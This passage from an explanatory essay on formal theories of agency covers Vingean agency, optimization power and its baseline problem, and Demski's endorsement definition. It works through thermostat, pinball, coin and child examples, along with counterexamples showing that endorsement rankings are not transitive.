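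Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that even this much objectivity is possible. They examine a related measure, which scores how well one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it maximizes a given utility function. A mouse walking toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each goal could predict the same steps. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a good reason to distrust a single score from a single setting. Kenton and colleagues' kind of experiment would distinguish some of the rival goals, for example if you fed the mouse first, but no experimenter can test every possible goal.

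### Density and temperature

Under all these definitions, an observer who learns to predict an agent perfectly can still call it an agent, but under the Vingean definition the observer no longer can. One commenter on Demski's post asked why this should be a problem, since agency is an abstraction and every abstraction becomes useless to someone who can easily compute the level below it. For example, you can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing the densities of gases and applying Archimedes' principle. With enough computing power, you could get the same answer by adding up the forces from all the individual molecules, but that wouldn't discredit the idea of density.

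Demski replied that the main problem is with expected utility theory. It is in many ways the best-developed theory of agency, but it makes no empirical predictions and is not connected to other notions of optimization that should be closely tied to agency. Demski thinks one cause may be that theorists leave out uncertainty, and compares this to studying entropy without uncertainty. Someone who understood a balloon atom by atom would notice that its size depends on the temperature of the air, but could not relate temperature to the atoms, because thermodynamics requires some notion of uncertainty.

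So Demski doesn't treat vanishing as a defect, but density and entropy behave differently when the observer learns more. Someone who tracks every molecule no longer needs density, but can still calculate it and will get the same figure as everyone else. Entropy, if it measures an observer's uncertainty, falls to zero. An observer who thinks a gas is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 arrangements assigns it log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of entropy, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits after learning the actual arrangement. Vingean agency is like entropy in this respect, because its definition requires that the observer can't predict the actions.

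However, the balloon doesn't shrink when someone learns where its molecules are. Similarly, Deep Blue would still have beaten Kasparov if a spectator had been able to predict its every move. Its ability to win is a fact about Deep Blue, and a complete theory of agency has to account for it. Demski can agree with this, because he offered Vingean agency as only one notion among several.

### The pinball

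The pinball that always ends up in the hole is a problem for the view that a predictable result and unpredictable steps are enough for agency. The best reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's post simplifies the pinball machine to branching tubes, where the ball falls left or right at random at each fork.

With ten forks, the ball has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths, each with a probability of 1/1,024 if both directions are equally likely at every fork. Every path leads to the bottom, so the ball is certain to get there. You can derive this result from the odds at each fork, without assuming that the ball has a goal. In the ten-turn chess game, only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves wins, so your odds for each move give you no reason to expect a win. To predict Kasparov's victory, you also need to know that he is trying to win.

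This suggests a test of replacing the actions with random draws from the observer's own forecasts, as RandomBlue does for chess, and seeing whether the result still happens. The pinball still reaches the hole, but the random chess player loses, and a driver who turns at random will probably miss the airport. Demski's definition needs a condition like this, because without it the observer's knowledge of the goal may not help predict the result.

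Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so its behavior can't show whether it wants to get there. The pinball has the same problem. Under Flint's definition, the pinball machine would be a weak optimizing system, like the ball in the valley. For Kenton and colleagues, the pinball is not an agent, because it would not take a different route if the hole moved.

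Another commenter pointed out that water under gravity doesn't flow uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. Flint's barrier shows that the ball alone has this same limit, while the ball with a robot doesn't.

### The thermostat

The thermostat is harder to exclude because it passes the random-draw test. Suppose a thermostat can both heat and cool, and every hour the weather and the guests push the room's temperature up or down by one degree, with equal probability, and the thermostat pushes it back. Without a forecast, you give heating and cooling even odds each hour. If a coin flip determined the action instead, the temperature would change by +2, 0 or −2 degrees each hour, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The variance is 2 per hour, so after 50 hours the standard deviation would be √100, or 10 degrees. The thermostat keeps the room at 20°C only because its actions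 offset disturbances that you can't predict.

The commenter who raised this case thought that Kasparov, the driver and the thermostat were all doing the same thing: choosing whatever action would produce the result in the circumstances. We know exactly how the thermostat chooses, almost enough about driving to do it ourselves, and next to nothing about how Kasparov wins. The commenter attributed this difference to our ignorance, not to anything mysterious about Kasparov. An outsider can tell that a box contains a control system because the result stays the same while the actions vary.

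Flint's definition supports this view. The room, heater and thermostat together form an optimizing system, which moves from a wide range of starting temperatures (the basin) to a narrow target. The room will recover if you open a window for ten minutes, but it may fall outside the basin if you leave the window open through a hard frost.

The representation theorems don't settle the thermostat's case. You could rank temperatures by how close they are to 20°C and say that the thermostat prefers the higher-ranked ones. But nothing in its behavior shows whether it prefers 19°C for sure or an even chance of 18°C or 20°C. Without choices of that kind, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can't produce a utility function.

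Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same reasoning may exclude Deep Blue. If bishops began to move like knights, a chess computer with built-in rules would keep planning with the old ones. An observer can therefore see a great deal of Vingean agency in a machine that fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

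Kagan and colleagues hold that a thermostat is not an agent because it never changes its own rules. They sort systems into three classes: those that react without memory, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own past activity. Only the last class can have agency. They classify thermostats inconsistently, putting on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the second. Neither class can have agency, though a thermostat that learned a household's habits might.

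An observer without a weather forecast sees some Vingean agency in the thermostat, but it is a much weaker example than Deep Blue. The observer lacks only the temperature reading and could do the thermostat's job with a thermometer and a switch, whereas Deep Blue's opponent lacks the skill to find its moves. Demski's post places both kinds of advantage on a single spectrum and doesn't say whether having better information should count as much as reasoning better.

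## A formal version: agency as endorsement

Demski formalized the idea in December 2023. The new definition depends on whether the observer, after learning what the agent chose, would make the same choice to pursue the agent's goal. Demski calls this relation endorsement and proposed it as a variation on Yudkowsky's optimization power that avoids a problem with the baseline.

### Optimization power and its baseline

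To calculate optimization power, *Measuring Optimization Power* requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a measure of how large each set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, you can simply count them. The power in bits is

log₂ (measure of all outcomes / measure of outcomes at least as preferred as the one achieved)

Suppose the drive to the airport passes ten junctions, with three ways to go at each. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. If 27 of them reach the airport in time, and the driver cares only about being on time, a driver who succeeds has hit a target that covers one route in 2,187, which corresponds to log₂ 2,187, or about 11.1 bits.

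The count treats every route as equally likely, as if the driver had turned at random. The answer depends heavily on this baseline. If you compare the driver with a typical resident who would catch the flight half the time, the same arrival shows only log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Yudkowsky observes that people often judge machines against their own abilities in this way, giving a machine no credit for solutions that seem obvious to a human, even ones that a chimpanzee would find very hard.

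Demski points out that the observer's actual beliefs are the wrong baseline, because the visitor already expects to arrive. If the visitor is 95 percent sure of catching the flight, catching it counts as only log₂ (1/0.95), or about 0.07, bits of optimization power, and this number shrinks as the visitor's trust in the driver grows.

To get back to 11.1 bits, the visitor has to imagine the same streets, car and traffic without the friend's competence. Demski accepts that it is often clear how to do this, but he suspects that any general procedure would first have to detect the agent to know what to remove. Optimization power would then only be a way to check on agents that someone has already found.

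A commenter defended the baseline with two examples. If you climb a hill expecting a forest and see rows of suburban houses, you realize that somebody planned them. Your expectations at the bottom of the hill didn't include any builders, so you don't need to delete any to get a baseline. If you admire a friend's competence, you can imagine what a typical person would have done in the friend's place and compare the results. Demski agreed that people can make such comparisons, but doubted that they have a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't rely on an agent detector. The second example seems to support him, since you can only put a typical person in your friend's place if you already know that your friend is the agent.

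A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a different problem, about using these bits as evidence that an optimizer is at work. Whether a result is evidence for an optimizer depends on whether that particular result is more likely with one than without one. If every optimizer you might meet would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

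### Endorsing a belief

Demski's alternative starts with beliefs. Let P₁ be the observer's probabilities and P₂ the agent's. The observer endorses the agent's belief about a statement X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

In words, if the observer learned that the agent gives X a probability of p, the observer would give X that probability too.

Suppose a coin has landed and only the agent has seen it. The observer gives heads a probability of 1/2 and thinks the agent reads coins correctly 99 times in 100. If the observer learns that the agent is 99 percent sure of heads, the observer will become 99 percent sure too. This requires the observer to think the agent is better informed about the coin, but not infallible.

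An overconfident agent fails the test for endorsement, though the observer can still learn a good deal from it by correcting for the overconfidence. If the agent is always 99 percent sure but reads coins correctly only nine times in ten, the observer will end up only 90 percent sure.

Endorsement is also stronger than the equality in the cheese example, where the observer's probability matched the average of what the agent might believe. Suppose someone never looks at the coin and, on a whim, becomes 99 percent sure of heads or of tails, with equal chance. Their average probability of heads is ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.5, which matches the observer's probability, but the observer would stay at 0.5 after learning which side they favored.

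The quotation marks in the formula mean that the agent's belief is an event in the observer's world, which the observer has to interpret as a belief about X. A commenter found it easier to picture two sets of probabilities that agree, P₁(X) = P₂(X), but noticed that this would make the relation symmetric. Demski answered that the asymmetry matters because an observer who could endorse only its own opinions could never improve them.

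According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, you should endorse your future beliefs in roughly this sense. Demski studies when endorsement holds rather than requiring it. For example, if you plan to be drunk on Saturday night, you have good reason not to endorse what you will believe then.

### Endorsing a choice

Choices need a separate definition because they can't always be averaged sensibly. If the choice is between doors 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2 could mean that door 2 is best or that all three look equally good. Demski therefore uses a choice function C, which gives the option someone would pick from a set A, given their beliefs and a goal. The observer endorses the agent's choice if

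C₁(A | "C₂(A) = a") = a

Both choice functions use the agent's goal, but C₁ uses the observer's beliefs, updated after learning that the agent chose a. The observer doesn't have to share the goal. A police officer might endorse a burglar's choice of house, meaning that the officer would pick the same one if planning a burglary.

Demski calls this "selection endorsement" if the value of an option depends only on the option itself. Suppose the goal is to name a factor of a 200-digit number. Whether the agent's answer is right doesn't depend on any fact about the outside world, so an observer who would copy the answer lacks only the computing power to find it.

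An earlier version of Demski's definition assumed that the observer always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Demski dropped this assumption because it gives the observer unlimited computing power, which makes it harder to recognize agents with limited computing power. An observer who could maximize perfectly would already know the factors and would not need the agent's answer.

In control endorsement, the formula has the same form, but the goal is a function U(ω, a) of both the state of the world ω and the choice a, so the value of an option also depends on the world. This formula is Demski's for seeing something as an agent, and so for taking the intentional stance toward it.

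In the coin example, the agent wins a dollar for calling the flip correctly, so the value of saying "heads" depends on how the coin landed. To an observer who hasn't seen the coin, either call is worth 50 cents on average. If the observer learns that the agent called heads, that call is now worth 99 cents on average and the other is worth 1 cent. The observer would copy the agent, and therefore sees it as an agent trying to call the coin.

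The airport visitor's actual beliefs now serve as the baseline, so the visitor no longer has to forget that the friend is a good driver. If the friend turns left, a visitor trying to reach the airport would also turn left, because the friend probably knows the way.

Endorsing a belief is a special case, because stating a probability is a choice that can be scored for accuracy. Suppose the penalty for stating a probability q for heads is (1 − q)² if the coin shows heads and q² if it shows tails. An observer who is 99 percent sure of heads expects a penalty of 0.99(1 − q)² + 0.01q², which is smallest at q = 0.99. So the observer does best by stating its real probability, and will copy the agent's number if and only if it endorses the agent's belief.

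Demski also uses this case to explain meaning. On this account, a symbol has meaning if something has optimized it to match the world. A liar who says "I am very wealthy" picks the words for their effect on the listener, not to match the world. The words get their meaning from the wider community of speakers, who correct mistakes and discourage lies.

### When the observer already knows the best choice

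Vingean agency disappears when the observer can predict the agent's actions. It is not obvious that endorsement does too, but we can use the coin to check.

Suppose the observer has now looked at the coin as well and thinks it shows heads. The observer reads coins correctly 90 percent of the time and the agent 99 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The observer expects the agent to call heads with probability

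0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

If the agent calls tails instead, the observer's probability of tails rises to

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

So the observer would switch to tails, and endorses the agent.

Now let the observer be right 99 percent of the time and the agent 90 percent. The probability that the agent calls heads is still 0.892, so the agent is exactly as predictable as before. But if the agent calls tails, the observer gives tails a probability of only about 0.08 and sticks with heads. The observer no longer endorses the agent, because the observer is now the better informed of the two.

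If the observer is certain that the coin shows heads and that the agent will call heads, whether the observer endorses the agent depends on which calls the formula covers. Demski acknowledged leaving out the quantifiers, the "for every" clauses that would settle this. If the formula covers only calls the agent might make, the observer endorses a perfectly predictable agent, and would equally endorse a broken machine that can only say "heads". If it covers every call, the observer must also consider what to do if the agent calls tails. An observer who would still believe the coin shows heads would call heads, and so does not endorse the agent.

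Nor does endorsement require a predictable result. An agent who calls coins correctly 51 percent of the time is worth copying if you know nothing about the coin, but you can hardly predict that its next call will be right. The formula therefore drops both halves of the Vingean combination unless one adds them back. Requiring the observer to consider at least two of the agent's choices possible would restore some unpredictability and exclude the broken machine. (The pinball remains awkward: every bounce leads to the hole, so whether the observer would copy a bounce depends on how the observer breaks ties.)

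### Ranking agents

Endorsement is all-or-nothing, whereas optimization power comes in degrees. Demski addresses this with conditional endorsement. An observer endorses Z given Y if, knowing what both agents chose, the observer would always choose what Z chose. If the observer endorses Z given Y but not Y given Z, the observer trusts Z more than Y.

Demski hoped that this would put agents in order, and expected it to be transitive: if Z ranks above Y and Y ranks above X, Z should rank above X. A commenter showed that it isn't. A fair coin is hidden from the observer, who wants to play 1 if it shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. Three others play first:

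- Y looks at the coin and plays accordingly, but misreads it 1/4 of the time.
- Z does the same, but misreads it only 1/100 of the time.
- X plays 1 exactly when Z has misread the coin, and otherwise plays 0.

Suppose the observer knows what Y and Z played. The chance that Z is right and Y is wrong is 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475, and the chance of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075. If they disagree, Z is therefore 33 times as likely as Y to be right, so the observer endorses Z given Y.

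If the observer knows what X and Y played, the observer learns nothing from X's play about the coin or Y's mistakes. The observer follows Y, who is right three times in four, and so endorses Y given X.

But the observer doesn't endorse Z given X. One time in a hundred, X plays 1, and the observer then knows that Z is wrong and does the opposite.

X is an odd competitor, because it isn't trying to match the coin and the observer has no reason to copy it. But a small change to the commenter's second counterexample, which uses probabilities instead of plays, shows that transitivity can fail even among agents that the observer endorses individually.

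In that version, Y and Z each misread the coin 1/4 of the time, independently. Y reports a probability of 0.75 for the side it saw. A fourth expert, A, knows both readings. If they agree, A reports 0.9 for that side, and if they differ, A reports 0.5. (The commenter gave 15/16 instead of 0.9, but 0.9 is correct because both readings are right nine times as often as both are wrong.) The observer endorses A given Y.

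Now let X pass on Y's reading with random errors, making more errors when Z has misread the coin. If X's report is right 65 percent of the time when Z is right and 55 percent when Z is wrong, X can honestly report those probabilities. The observer endorses X alone, and endorses Y given X because X adds only noise to Y's reading. But the observer can infer from a report of 55 percent that Z is wrong. If A then reports 0.9 for heads, both Y and Z must have seen heads, so the coin certainly shows tails and the observer doesn't endorse A given X.

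Demski welcomed the original counterexample and wondered whether some other measure of relative endorsement would be transitive. Ranking agents by how often the observer expects them to be right would be transitive, but it wouldn't determine whom the observer should follow after hearing from several of them.

### Children

Another commenter objected that children are clearly agents even though adults do everything more competently. This objection applies to endorsement, because a parent who knows where the cookies are won't copy a child who looks in the wrong cupboard.

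Demski replied that children often surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, so they often count as agents. When they don't, one can judge them using the beliefs of an observer with less time, memory or data. A guest who has never been in the kitchen might well follow the child to the cookies. Demski had already suggested that the observer should judge from its prior, meaning its beliefs before it saw the relevant evidence. An observer who has seen the coin will endorse the agent again if it judges from its earlier belief that heads and tails were equally likely.

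This explains how you can know more than a child and still see the child as an agent. But, as with the ants in 2022, whether something counts as an agent depends on which perspectives count. Even a weathervane is worth copying for someone who can't feel the wind and wants to point into it. Demski suggests studying observers with different limits on their computing power, but doesn't say how limited an observer can be before its endorsement stops counting.

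### Endorsement and Flint's definition

In the same discussion, Demski compared endorsement with Flint's definition of an optimizing system as one that returns to its course after a disturbance. Demski expected endorsement to be more useful for making AI safe, but admitted having no well-developed argument for this.

Flint's definition suits a continuing goal such as "be president" better than a dated one such as "become president in 2030", because it requires a system that follows stable rules as it moves toward its target. With endorsement, you can handle the dated goal by asking whether you would copy a candidate's decisions if you wanted to be president in 2030.

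Demski is also suspicious of Flint's use of disturbances that may never happen. But endorsement can involve imaginary cases too, since the observer may have to consider how to respond to a choice the agent never makes. An experimenter can at least often try out Flint's disturbances.

Endorsement has a clearer advantage over optimization when the question is whether to trust a system. An optimizing system may be very good at reaching a target that nobody else wants. Demski calls endorsement "absolute" when the observer would copy the agent's choices to pursue the observer's own goals. He thinks it is more plausible that people could show they should absolutely endorse some AI than that they could model the world in enough detail to prove that building it would have good results.

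Demski speculated that an observer who absolutely endorses an agent should be willing to let it rewrite the observer's own program. In their 2025 work on trust, Demski and colleagues use a different test, under which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Endorsing a choice means only that you can't improve on it with what you know now, while trust in the 2025 sense also requires that you wouldn't improve the chooser. For example, an observer who can't see the coin would endorse Y's play and copy it, but wouldn't trust Y in this sense, because the observer would gladly give Y better eyesight.

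The endorsement definition also doesn't specify how the observer translates the agent's thoughts into its own terms, though the quotation marks in the formulas presuppose such a translation. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski hopes for a formal account of agency that can handle changes in a reasoner's basic concepts, and says this hope comes mostly from a theory of concepts by the researcher Sam Eisenstat.
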